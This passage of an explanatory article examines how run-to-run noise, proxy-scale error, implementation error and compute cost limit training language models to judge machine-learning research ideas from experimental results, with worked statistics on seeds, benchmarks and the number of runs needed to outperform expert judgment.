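# Noise, cost and scale mismatch when experimental results are used to train research judgment

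## What it means to train research judgment on experimental results

Research judgment, also called research taste, is the ability to tell which ideas or experiments are worth the time and money before running an experiment. It matters a lot in machine learning because testing an idea for a better model can take days of programming and many hours on expensive chips, and promising ideas often fail.

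Research judgment matters more now that language models propose ideas by the hundred and write much of the code that tests them, because no one can run every proposal. Several groups have therefore tried to train this judgment into the models. The obvious source of training data is what experienced researchers say about ideas. Outcome-based training instead uses the record of how experiments turned out. How well this can work depends on how informative the results are. Results in machine learning vary from one run to the next, they often come from models far smaller than the ones people care about, and each one takes computing time to produce. It is still an open question how many results a model must train on before it judges ideas better than an expert.

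Definitions of research taste differ somewhat. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) counts choosing problems and interpreting results as part of taste, and measures the experimental part of the skill as compute efficiency. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "research judgment" more narrowly, to mean deciding what to try.

### Two changes to a training recipe

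A training recipe consists of a model's architecture, its training data, and the settings of the algorithm that adjusts its weights. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to improve one such recipe. The recipe trains a small model, with 124 million weights, on web text for 25 minutes on eight GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in machine learning. The score depends on the validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text outside its training data, so a lower loss is better.

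One of the proposals was to replace RMSNorm, a step that rescales the numbers passing between layers, with LayerNorm, which also shifts them to a mean of zero. Another was to keep a running average of the weights during training and evaluate the averaged model. Both are simple to code, and at 25 minutes a run, a team could try both without judging them first. Judgment matters more when the recipe is for a model that trains for weeks on thousands of chips and the team can make only one attempt.

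The natural measure of success is the gain over the unchanged recipe. Lin and colleagues define it as the reference loss minus the new loss, so if the old recipe ends at 3.255 and the new one at 3.247, the gain is 0.008. But Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models as AI Research World Models* that a new data mixture or learning-rate schedule (the plan for how large each training step is) may help with one model and budget and do nothing, or harm, with another. Asking which of the two changes is better therefore requires naming the target scale, which is the model size and compute at which the team plans to use the idea.

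### Two teachers

Expert opinion is the easier teacher to hire. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, had two PhD researchers rate 2,000 ideas on a scale from −2 to 2, and did much the same with three language models in the role of researcher. From each rater's scores they trained a reward model, a model whose output stands in for the rater's verdict, and then used it to train an idea generator. The aim there is openly personal, since a good idea is one that this particular researcher likes. Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaReward*, draw on a wider public: their reward model learns from peer reviews and citations, along with synthetic comparisons. (Citation counts, on which Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, train their judge, are a different signal again, a record of what a field took up.)

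Some questions can be judged only by opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collected researchers' preferences between proposals for AI safety research, much of which concerns the risks of systems that do not exist yet. No experiment available now can settle which of those proposals was better. Experts often disagree about them, so the raters discussed their differences in pairs before finalizing their scores.

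A model trained to reproduce reviewers' opinions also learns their mistakes. Pooling many raters removes individual quirks, but not errors that the whole field shares. Experimental results can correct those errors, because if every reviewer dislikes an idea and the loss falls anyway, the label still records the fall. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, make the converse point that a novel and well-argued idea can still fail in practice. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, call comparing two ideas an objective task because anyone can obtain the ground truth by implementing both.

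The result of a single run is weaker evidence than the term "ground truth" suggests, and even one run is expensive. Lin and colleagues estimate the cost for a modest case. Training a model of 486 million weights on 8 billion tokens (word fragments) takes about 45 hours on a single B200, a recent high-end GPU. A training programme with 100 updates, 32 research situations per update and 8 proposals per situation needs 25,600 such runs, or 1,152,000 GPU-hours, which would cost over $16 million. This cost pushes researchers toward smaller and shorter experiments, which are worse guides to how large ones will turn out.

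Skilled researchers also start with an expert prior, which is what they believe about an idea's value, and how firmly, before seeing any result. Someone who has seen thirty changes to the normalization step fail to help will want more than one good run before believing in the thirty-first, and that caution is probably sound. Outcome-based training has to supply enough evidence to improve on such beliefs, which already draw on many past experiments.

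### Three ways of learning from results

**Supervised learning on idea pairs** uses experiments that somebody has already run. An idea pair consists of two competing ideas for one goal, with a label for which of them did better. Wen and colleagues extract theirs from conference papers. Each example gives a research goal in the form of several benchmarks (standard tests with a numerical score) and a description of each idea, and the label goes to the idea that wins on more of the benchmarks. Mule and colleagues build pairs from public leaderboards instead, one benchmark at a time, and train by minimizing

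−log P(y | g, h_A, h_B)

where g is the goal, h_A and h_B are the two descriptions, and y is the recorded winner. In words, the model assigns each idea a probability of winning, and training raises the probability of the one that did win. If the record is wrong, training pushes just as hard in the wrong direction.

The source of the pairs affects what the label means. Wen and colleagues compare ideas only within a single paper, because two papers may differ in data preparation or settings that have nothing to do with the ideas. Leaderboard entries often come from different papers, so a leaderboard label can also reflect those differences. But it shows which idea did better on a particular benchmark, which a majority vote over several benchmarks hides.

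**Reinforcement learning with the result as reward** generates new experiments during training. The model proposes ideas, an executor (the person or program that turns an idea into code and runs it) tests them, and the measured result becomes the reward. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The model samples a group of ideas for the same prompt, and each idea receives a reward. Training then raises the probability of ideas that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of those that score below it.

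An idea's advantage is (r − mean) / standard deviation, where r is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of its group. Suppose four ideas earn gains of 8, 5, 1 and −2 thousandths. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 3.8, so the advantages are roughly 1.3, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.3. If every gain were a tenth as large, the advantages would be the same. Dividing by the standard deviation is convenient when rewards come in different units, but it also means that a group whose ideas differ only by luck moves the model as strongly as a group with real differences. Lin and colleagues subtract the mean but don't divide, so their training signal still reflects the size of the spread.

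Si and colleagues apply GRPO to the recipe described above in groups of 128 ideas. Each idea runs on eight GPUs, so testing a whole group at once takes 1,024 GPUs. The reward is one divided by the validation loss, or zero if the code fails. Lin and colleagues avoid most of that computation by having a second language model predict each gain from past records, and they run only a small share of the proposals. Mule and colleagues also use reinforcement learning, but they reward the model for naming the recorded winner of an existing pair, which requires no new experiment.

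**Search** keeps whatever scores better. In the simplest version, a program edits a training script, runs it for a few minutes, and keeps the edit if the loss went down. Si and colleagues built a version that works in batches. For part of each batch, the model sees earlier ideas that beat the baseline and proposes variants that combine their strengths. For the rest, it sees a random sample of earlier ideas and has to propose something unlike them. The split starts at half and half and shifts toward variants. The model's weights never change, so anything the search learns is stored in the list of ideas and scores that it carries forward. This is training only in a loose sense, but it depends on results in the same way, and an idea that scored well by luck is added to the list just like one that deserved its score.

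### What a result measures

In all of these methods the quantity of interest is the true effect, the average gain an idea would give at the target scale over many well-implemented runs. The model never sees it. What the model sees is closer to this:

> observed result = true effect at target scale + implementation and tuning error + error from the proxy's scale + run-to-run noise

*Implementation and tuning error* is the part of a result that comes from how the executor carried out the idea. The code may contain a bug, or the learning rate may suit the old recipe and not the new one. The error can also make an idea look better than it is, when someone tunes the new version more carefully than the reference. Jaffe and Sherburn note that a coding agent can implement the same description in ways that are all correct but subtly different. In an extreme case, Si and colleagues give a zero to an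 idea whose code fails. They describe the effect as noise in the reward, but most of it is probably implementation error, because an executor that cannot build an idea once will tend to fail again.

*Error from the proxy's scale* arises because most results come from proxy runs, which are cheaper experiments that stand in for the one of interest by using a smaller model, less data or shorter training. According to *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, data teams at frontier AI companies routinely use proxy runs to choose the data for full-scale training. Fidelity is how close a proxy run is to the full experiment. The 25-minute run has high fidelity for someone who wants a 124-million-weight model and low fidelity for someone planning a model a thousand times larger. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, a guide to building language models, warns that promising small-scale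 ablations (runs that alter one component to see what it contributes) sometimes do not carry over to larger scales.

*Run-to-run noise* is the spread of results when a team repeats the same experiment with different seeds. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Results can vary even with a fixed seed, because some GPU operations give slightly different answers each time and the scoring may also be noisy. Wang and colleagues include this noise in their definitions, where each change to a recipe has a distribution of possible outcomes, an experiment draws one of them, and a predictor should aim for the median.

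Averaging repeated runs reduces only the run-to-run noise. If single runs have standard deviation σ, the average of n runs has standard deviation σ/√n, so four runs halve the noise and a hundred cut it to a tenth. The other errors are the same in every repeat, because every repeat uses the same code at the same small scale. An invented example shows how this can affect the choice between the two recipe changes. The figures are in thousandths of a unit of loss and don't reflect the real merits of either change.

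| Change | True effect | Implementation and tuning | Proxy's scale | Noise in one run | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | +2 | 0 | +5 | +1 | +8 |
| LayerNorm | +4 | −1 | −1 | +3 | +5 |

With one run each, weight averaging leads LayerNorm by 3, although LayerNorm is the better change at the target scale. If the team repeats both runs until the noise is negligible, weight averaging scores +7 and LayerNorm +2. The lead grows to 5, and the team becomes statistically confident in the wrong choice. Reducing the implementation error would instead take a second, independent implementation or more careful tuning, and reducing the scale error would take larger runs.

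Errors do less damage when they affect both candidates equally. If the reference run happened to end with an unusually high loss, both gains look too large by the same amount. This distorts the comparison of either change with the old recipe, but not the comparison between the two changes. Likewise, a proxy that overstates every gain equally still puts the candidates in the right order. That order is often what matters when choosing among ideas. The usual measure of how closely two orders match is a rank correlation, which ranges from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones and is near 0 for unrelated ones.

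Spearman's rank correlation, which Wang and colleagues use to compare predicted with measured gains, equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) when there are no ties, where n is the number of candidates and d is the difference between a candidate's two ranks. If four ideas finish in the order A, B, C, D in small runs and B, A, C, D in large ones, A and B each move one place, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.8. Despite this high correlation, a team with the budget for only one large run would have chosen A, although B was the best idea at that scale.

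## How much results vary when an experiment is repeated

Run-to-run noise is the only error in a result that a team can measure directly, and its size shows which gains are too small to trust. A result depends on the seeds, the hardware, when training stops, and which questions are in the test.

### Seeds and hardware

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of initial weights from that of data order. They trained a model with 300 million weights on 200 million tokens of web text for 16 passes. The standard deviation of the validation loss was 0.0082 across five runs in which both the initial weights and the data order changed, 0.0076 across five in which only the initial weights changed, and 0.0072 across five in which only the data order changed.

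If the two sources acted independently, their variances would add, and standard deviations of 0.0076 and 0.0072 would combine to about 0.0105. The measured value is lower, at 0.0082. Perhaps either change alone is enough to put training on a different path, so a second adds little. Kim and colleagues connect their figures to earlier work in which a very small instability produced most of the variance in the final loss. Five runs are too few to confirm this explanation, because the 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from five runs is about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. But if it is right, tiny rounding differences between GPU runs could produce much of the usual spread even when a team fixes every seed. Kim and colleagues treat initialization and data order as the only random parts of their runs, so their figures don't show how much variation the hardware would add.

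Noise of this size could by itself produce the gain in the earlier example, where one recipe ended at a loss of 3.255 and another at 3.247, a difference of 0.008. Each of the two runs has its own noise, so the standard deviation of the measured gain is √2 × 0.0082, or about 0.0116. If the noise is normally distributed, a change with no effect would show a gain of 0.008 or more about a quarter of the time.

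The same gain of 0.008 would be much more convincing in the setup used in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026). The paper reports a standard deviation of 0.0027 across five seeds for a model of 50 million weights trained on 6 billion tokens, with nearly all of the variation due to the seeds rather than the finite validation set. A useless change would reach 0.008 there only about 2% of the time. The two setups differ in model size, data and training settings, and it's hard to say which of these causes the threefold difference in noise, so a team has to measure the noise in its own setup.

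Repeated runs sometimes include outliers, so the noise is not always bell-shaped. *Straight to Zero* (2025) describes training a 111-million-weight model five times under each of several learning-rate schedules. The spread was very low except when the learning rate stayed constant at its highest setting, where the loss sometimes spiked during training and some models never fully recovered. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) similarly found mostly consistent training, with a few outlier runs, across ten seeds at each of five model sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. An idea that makes training less stable can therefore change the spread of results as well as the average, and repeating only the old recipe would not reveal this.

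Giving both recipes the same seeds may remove some of the noise from a comparison. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026), models with 124 million weights that differed in one seed had training losses about 0.011 to 0.016 apart, averaged over all of training. Runs that shared both seeds but followed different, carefully matched learning-rate schedules stayed within 0.0026 of each other. This suggests that a small disturbance doesn't always bring back the full spread. However, the schedules were meant to produce the same loss curve, and recipes with different architectures may not stay so close.

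### Where training stops

A model's test scores also fluctuate during a single training run. Teams save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals and usually report the score of the last one. In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested whether a short warm-up on artificial sequences, such as interleaved brackets, helps a model learn from ordinary text afterwards. To check how much the choice of checkpoint matters, they computed the gain in each of 12 comparisons, covering three model sizes and four data mixtures, both from the last checkpoint and as an average over the second half of training.

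The two methods agreed on the direction of the effect in all 12 comparisons of the mean score on ten general benchmarks. They disagreed in six on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. In one case, the last checkpoint showed a gain of 2.93 points and the average showed a loss of 0.28. Someone who recorded only the last checkpoint would have labelled that warm-up a clear success on grammar.

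### The finite number of test questions

Even a perfectly repeatable training run would leave some uncertainty, because a benchmark contains only some of the questions it could have contained. If a model answers a share p of N questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / N)

With 1,000 questions and 50% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.25 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 3.1 points either way. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

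The difference between two models is noisier still if each takes a different test. With 1,000 separate questions each, its standard error is √2 × 1.6, or 2.2 points. Giving both models the same questions helps because they tend to find the same ones hard, and questions on which they agree cancel out of the difference. Suppose only model A is right on a share b of the questions and only model B on a share c. The difference is b − c, and its standard error is

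√((b + c − (b − c)²) / N)

If A is right and B is wrong on 11% of 1,000 questions, and the reverse is true on 9%, the gap in accuracy is 2 points with a standard error of 1.4 points. If the shares are 6% and 4%, the gap is still 2 points, but the standard error falls to 1.0.

A model that writes out its answers may also get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) therefore splits the variance of a score into prediction noise, from differences between answers to the same question, and data noise, from the choice of questions. Comparing models on the same questions reduces data noise, and averaging several answers to each question reduces prediction noise. Neither removes the variation between training runs, since a different seed produces a different model.

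Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) made an early large comparison of training noise with test-set error in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten 7-billion-weight models on 210 billion tokens each, keeping the data order fixed and changing only the random seed for the initial weights. They concluded that the spread across seeds was generally well below the 95% interval implied by the size of the test. But they were comparing one standard deviation with 1.96 standard errors, so the table, in percentage points, divides their intervals by 1.96 to make the two comparable.

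| Benchmark | Questions | Standard deviation across seeds | Standard error from the test's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (causes and effects) | 100 | 2.15 | 4.2 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 164 | 1.11 | 2.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 14,042 | 0.57 | 0.37 |

On this basis, test-set error and variation between training seeds are about equal for GSM8K, and seed variation is larger for MMLU. A team that adds enough questions to make test-set error negligible can still have substantial training noise.

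Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) report a more extreme case in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. They fine-tuned existing models to reason in Greek and spent several weeks building new training sets to raise accuracy. They then trained one configuration, based on a 36-billion-weight model, with three different seeds, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. They estimated training variance at roughly twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points.

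Part of the drop came from one model shifting from "true" to "unknown" on logic questions, which cut the share of true statements it recognized from 84.7% to 17.3%. The sampling formula treats questions as independent draws, but a shift like this changes many answers together, so a longer test would not average it away. With only three runs, the standard deviation of 4.4 points has a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7, so "twice" is a rough figure. Kirouane and Petrocheilos lacked the resources to run as many seeds as their smaller effects required. They advise measuring the spread before testing any ideas, which they had not done themselves.

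### The ratio of signal to noise

A team can tolerate more noise when its candidates are further apart. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, used this relationship to measure how useful a benchmark is for making decisions. They first trained 20 models of 1 billion weights, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders, which took 23,000 GPU-hours. They also tracked how scores changed between checkpoints. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, a 1-billion-weight model's scores spanned 1.7 points across its last 30 checkpoints.

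Benchmarks on which scores jumped between late checkpoints were also the ones on which scores varied with the seed. Across benchmarks, checkpoint noise accounted for 82% of the variance in initialization noise and 86% of the variance in data-order noise. Heineman and colleagues therefore use the cheaper quantity, which needs only one training run:

> noise = standard deviation of the scores of the last n checkpoints / their mean
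>
> signal = (highest score − lowest score among the candidate models) / mean score
>
> signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

In one comparison, CommonsenseQA and MMLU had nearly the same signal (0.056 and 0.054) but different noise (0.010 and 0.004), so their signal-to-noise ratios were about 6 and 14. Checkpoint noise can help identify noisy benchmarks because it correlates with noise across seeds, but the two can still differ in size, so checkpoint noise can't replace an error bar across seeds.

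To test whether the ratio of signal to noise predicts good decisions, they used models trained on 25 different collections of text. For each benchmark, they measured decision accuracy, the share of pairs of collections that small models (60 to 750 million weights) ranked in the same order as models with 1 billion weights. Random guessing would score 50%. Across benchmarks, the ratio predicted decision accuracy with a correlation of 0.79, but neither signal nor noise alone predicted it.

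Heineman and colleagues tried more than twenty measures of signal and kept the one that correlated best with decision accuracy. This probably inflates the correlation, though the effect seems small, since the standard deviation of the candidates' scores divided by their mean works almost as well. A larger limitation is that signal depends on the whole set of candidates. Twenty-five collections of web text can differ a great deal, and a benchmark that separates the best from the worst may still fail to separate two small changes to one recipe.

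They tested three remedies, one of which was to drop the noisiest parts of a benchmark. Keeping only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points, despite leaving far fewer questions. Some of the discarded subjects were probably bad tests. Of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of the questions contain errors, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. Larger benchmarks were not always more reliable. A set of about 30,000 machine-written questions was noisier than 300 questions from ARC Easy, the simpler companion to ARC Challenge.

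Another remedy, averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints, raised decision accuracy on the average of all 30 benchmarks from 68.9% to 71.3%. On most individual benchmarks, accuracy changed by about a point or less, and sometimes fell. Averaging adds little cost because the training is already done, but it reduces only the variation within a run. The remaining remedy, changing what the benchmark measures, had the largest effects.

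### Loss and pass/fail scores

Accuracy discards information, because it stays the same when a model raises its probability for the right answer from 20% to 40% but still prefers a wrong one. Small models fail nearly every hard mathematics problem, so their accuracy depends on a few lucky successes. Heineman and colleagues instead measured bits per byte, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct answer, divided by the answer's length. Like the validation loss, this measure reflects small improvements on every question.

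The switch raised the signal-to-noise ratio on Minerva MATH, a set of mathematics problems, from 1.9 to 88.6. When 150-million-weight models were used to predict the ranking of 1-billion-weight models, decision accuracy rose from 51%, no better than chance, to 90%. Decision accuracy improved on 90% of the benchmarks. The gains were largest on mathematics and programming, where small models rarely produce a complete correct answer.

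Madaan and colleagues had also found that continuous measures were steadier, but their ratio was harder to interpret. They divided the average score of ten identical models by its standard deviation, so a measure that barely varies gets a high ratio even if it carries no information. On MMLU, the continuous score averaged 0.2511 with a standard deviation of 0.0007, a ratio of 348. Choosing evenly among four options would give 0.25, so the models had shown almost no knowledge. Dividing the spread among different models by the noise, as Heineman and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

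The format of a question also affects how much scores vary. In the standard version of MMLU, a model picks a letter from A to D. When Madaan and colleagues scored the text of each answer instead, the standard deviation across seeds fell from 0.57 to 0.22 points, and scores began to rise steadily during training. But large trained models do better with letters. Llama 3 70B scored 78.7% with them and 60.6% without. The format that gives clearer results in a small experiment may therefore be a poor measure of the final model's ability.

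A measure that varies little between runs may also be the wrong one to use. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight training runs of 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly, even when only the initial weights changed. HellaSwag and perplexity, which is a transformation of the loss, were relatively stable, but the paper describes perplexity alone as an unreliable indicator of what a model can do. Rewarding ideas for lowering the loss makes the reward less noisy, but a lower loss may not lead to better results on the tasks the team cares about.

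### Whether larger models are less noisy

Some evidence suggests that larger models give more consistent results. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. Only the larger models grew more alike again late in training. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* reports that the error caused by the finite validation set fell as models grew.

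Choosing between ideas gets easier if the noise falls faster than the differences between candidates (the signal). Heineman and colleagues estimated both at several model sizes. They took the noise from the last 30 checkpoints of one run at each size, and the signal from publicly released models trained with similar amounts of computation. Their figures for models with 1.5 billion and 32 billion weights are below.

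| Benchmark | Noise, 1.5B | Noise, 32B | Signal, 1.5B | Signal, 32B | Ratio, 1.5B | Ratio, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.180 | 0.028 | 39.8 | 8.2 |
| MMLU | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.139 | 0.061 | 14.5 | 5.2 |
| GSM8K | 0.153 | 0.024 | 0.587 | 0.160 | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.251 | 0.047 | 0.221 | 0.167 | 0.9 | 3.6 |

Noise fell sharply on mathematics and programming, partly because dividing by a higher average score makes the same fluctuation look smaller. Noise also fell on HellaSwag, but the differences between models shrank much more, so the benchmark became worse at distinguishing them. The 7.7-point range in the Greek experiment shows that size does not guarantee stability in fine-tuning.

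Direct evidence about large models is scarce because few teams repeat large runs. The ten 7-billion-weight models that Madaan and colleagues trained are an unusually large set. Yamaguchi and colleagues needed about 1,136 GPU-hours to train one 3-billion-weight model on 21 billion tokens, so they repeated only one of their configurations, with three seeds. The average score of the ordinary recipe varied by 0.5 points between seeds, while the gain from the warm-up stayed between 1.7 and 1.9 points. They ran their 7-billion-weight comparison once.

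All the main results in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) come from single runs, but the researchers also estimated variation using less compute than full repeats would need. For one model with 1.6 billion weights, they repeated the last 10% of training on three different portions of data. The average benchmark score had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points across the three versions. Because these versions shared the first 90% of their training, this figure leaves out any variation from the initial weights and most of the variation from data order, so it is best read as a lower bound on the variation between full runs.

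### Errors that repetition cannot reveal

Repeating an experiment shows only the effects of what changes between repeats, so it can't reveal an error that every repeat shares. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that all 12 of their fine-tuned models scored worse than the original on commonsense questions, by 3 points. When they asked the same questions in a format that constrained the answer, the fine-tuned models scored 1.7 points better than the original. The models still had the knowledge, but the first scoring method depended on how they expressed it in long answers. A thirteenth model scored that way would presumably have shown the same deficit, so the agreement among the 12 could be mistaken for strong evidence that the training had damaged them.

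They had a similar experience when comparing languages. One of their models seemed to do 17.5 points worse when it reasoned in Greek than in English, but the English questions were easier. With the same questions and the same answer language, the gap was 1.4 points, well within the noise. This kind of error can do more harm than random noise to a model that learns from experimental results, because the model is rewarded or penalized for the same ideas, for the same wrong reason, each time the experiment is repeated.

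## How many results it takes to improve on an expert's judgment

If an experiment has no systematic error, the number of runs needed to tell which of two ideas is better depends on the run-to-run noise and on how much the ideas differ. Training a model to judge new ideas better than an expert usually takes far more results, because the model has to learn from many different comparisons. The figures below are original calculations from standard formulas unless a source is named.

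### Repeating one comparison

Take a run-to-run noise (σ) of 0.008 in the validation loss, close to what Kim and colleagues measured for a model with 300 million weights. Suppose idea A is truly better than idea B by Δ, and the noise is normally distributed. The measured gap between one run of each then averages Δ, with a standard deviation of √2σ, or about 0.0113. The better idea comes out ahead with probability

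Φ(Δ / (√2σ))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. If the true gap is 0.01, the probability is 81%. If it is 0.002, the probability is 57%, little better than a coin toss.

Averaging n runs of each idea divides the standard deviation by √n. Since Φ(1.645) is 0.95, a team that wants to pick the better idea 95% of the time needs Δ√n / (√2σ) to equal 1.645, which gives

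> n = 2 (1.645σ / Δ)²

This comes to 4 runs of each idea for a gap of 0.01 and 87 for a gap of 0.002. A gap one fifth the size takes about 25 times as many runs.

Publishing a claim takes more evidence than making a choice, because the team must also show that the gap is unlikely to be luck. The usual formula replaces 1.645 with the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided 5% error rate, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. That nearly triples the counts, to 11 and 252. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies this formula to reinforcement learning and calculates that each configuration needs 16 seeds to establish a gain of 5 percentage points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. These figures imply noise of about 5 points per run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates only 9 runs per agent for a 2-point gain, or 15 for a 95% chance of detecting it, which implies noise of about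 1.5 points. That noise comes from testing the same agents repeatedly without retraining them. A team that used the smaller figure to plan its training runs could run only a tenth of the seeds it needs.

When two ideas would score almost the same, it may not be worth finding out which is better. If they differ by 0.002, choosing between them after one run of each picks the worse one 43% of the time, but the average loss per choice is only 0.0009. With a gap of 0.01, mistakes are rarer but the average loss rises to 0.0019. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises researchers to decide on the smallest improvement they care about, estimate the noise from a pilot of perhaps 10 seeds, and then work out how many runs to do.

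That advice applies to paired runs, in which both candidates use the same seed. If paired results have a correlation of ρ, the required number of pairs is (1 − ρ) times the number above, so a correlation of 0.5 would cut 87 to 44. But the formula assumes the noise is known, and a few repeats give only a rough estimate of it. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), which studies training on the same text several times, bases some comparisons on three pairs of seeds. With only three pairs, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors either way instead of 1.96. That was enough to establish a difference of 0.0138 bits per byte between two model sizes, but not a difference of 0.0030.

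Even three repeats are unusual for larger models. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) cites two recent comparisons that ran each method only once on models with 1 to 8 billion weights. If the noise were still 0.008 at that size, the true gap between two methods would have to be at least 0.019 for one run of each to be enough to identify the better method 95% of the time.

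### What an expert's opinion is worth in runs

An expert prior is a first estimate of the gap. Suppose the expert expects A to beat B by m, with a standard deviation of t around that guess. The experiment gives a second estimate, d, the average gap over n pairs of runs, whose variance is 2σ²/n. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, a weighted average wm + (1 − w)d has variance

w²t² + (1 − w)² · 2σ²/n

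Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight that makes this variance smallest, w = (2σ²/n) / (t² + 2σ²/n). The best combined estimate is then

> (n₀m + nd) / (n₀ + n), where n₀ = 2σ²/t²

The expert's opinion therefore counts for as much as n₀ pairs of runs. If the expert's uncertainty about the gap is 0.01, n₀ is 1.3, so two pairs outweigh the opinion. If the uncertainty is 0.002, n₀ is 32.

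Suppose an expert expects A to win by 0.002, but a single pair of runs has B ahead by 0.010. If the expert's uncertainty is 0.01, the combined estimate is that B is better by 0.0033. If the uncertainty is 0.002, the combined estimate still favors A by 0.0016, and it would take seven pairs with the same average result for the estimate to favor B. In both cases, a training method that uses the single result as its label would teach the model that B is better.

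This assumes that the expert's confidence is justified. An expert who claims to be within 0.002 but typically misses by 0.01 should get the weight of 1.3 pairs, not 32. A team can check this by comparing past forecasts with results, as long as it allows for noise in the results. If the differences between the forecasts and the gaps measured in single pairs have a standard deviation of 0.015, the expert's own error is √(0.015² − 2 × 0.008²), or about 0.01. To measure the noise in their benchmark, Jaffe and Sherburn re-ran 24 experiments nine times each with new seeds. They also point out that a researcher who can predict a result can skip that experiment and spend the budget on less certain ones.

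Language models also have priors. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models could predict the effect of proposed changes on scores in eight small machine-learning tasks, without seeing any past results. The predictions of the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an R² of 0.49, accounting for about half of the variance. Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so some of the remaining variance may be unpredictable noise.

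If the 0.49 applied to true effects, such a prediction would be as informative as about 0.49/0.51 of a run times the ratio of the noise variance to the variance of the ideas' true effects. That is about one run when the two variances are equal, and a tenth of a run when the noise variance is a tenth of the variance in true effects. Prior knowledge therefore replaces the most runs when the candidates' true effects are similar. In five pretraining setups, Wang and colleagues measured a standard deviation across seeds of 0.0034 to 0.0057 bits per byte. Choosing 3 of 16 candidates at random missed the best gain by 0.008 to 0.015 on average, so a single run would separate many of the candidates fairly well.

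### Testing whether a judge is better than an expert

Testing a trained model's research judgment takes many pairs of ideas that it has not seen before. Suppose the model picks the recorded winner in 65% of pairs and the expert does so in 60%, so the gap in accuracy, g, is 0.05. Each pair scores +1 if only the model is right, −1 if only the expert is right, and 0 if they agree, since those pairs don't show which is more accurate. If they disagree on a share q of the pairs, the score has a mean of g and a variance of q − g².

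With N independent pairs, a one-sided test with a 5% error rate needs an average above 1.645√(q/N). To pass the test 80% of the time, the true gap must exceed that threshold by 0.842√((q − g²)/N). Solving for N gives

> N = ((1.645√q + 0.842√(q − g²)) / g)²

If they disagree on 30% of pairs, the judge needs about 740 pairs to demonstrate its 5-point lead. Other cases vary widely.

| Judge's accuracy | Expert's accuracy | Share of pairs with disagreement | Pairs needed |
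|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 60% | 10% | 245 |
| 65% | 60% | 30% | 740 |
| 65% | 60% | 47% (independent errors) | 1,160 |
| 70% | 60% | 30% | 185 |
| 62% | 60% | 30% | 4,640 |

Wen and colleagues compared their trained system with human experts on 45 pairs. If the system and the experts disagreed on 30% of the pairs, the test would reliably detect only accuracy gaps of about 20 percentage points or more. Wrong labels shrink the measured gap, so more pairs are needed to detect it.

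The formula also assumes that pairs are independent, but most datasets use the same result in more than one pair. Twenty ideas on one leaderboard produce 190 pairs from only 20 results, so a bug in one idea's score could make up to 19 labels wrong. Mule and colleagues built their 10,619 training pairs from at most 2,893 ideas, so each idea appears in at least seven pairs on average.

Results from one codebase also share its data, its settings and its quirks. If the errors of m such results have a correlation of ρ with one another, together they contain as much information about other codebases as

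m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

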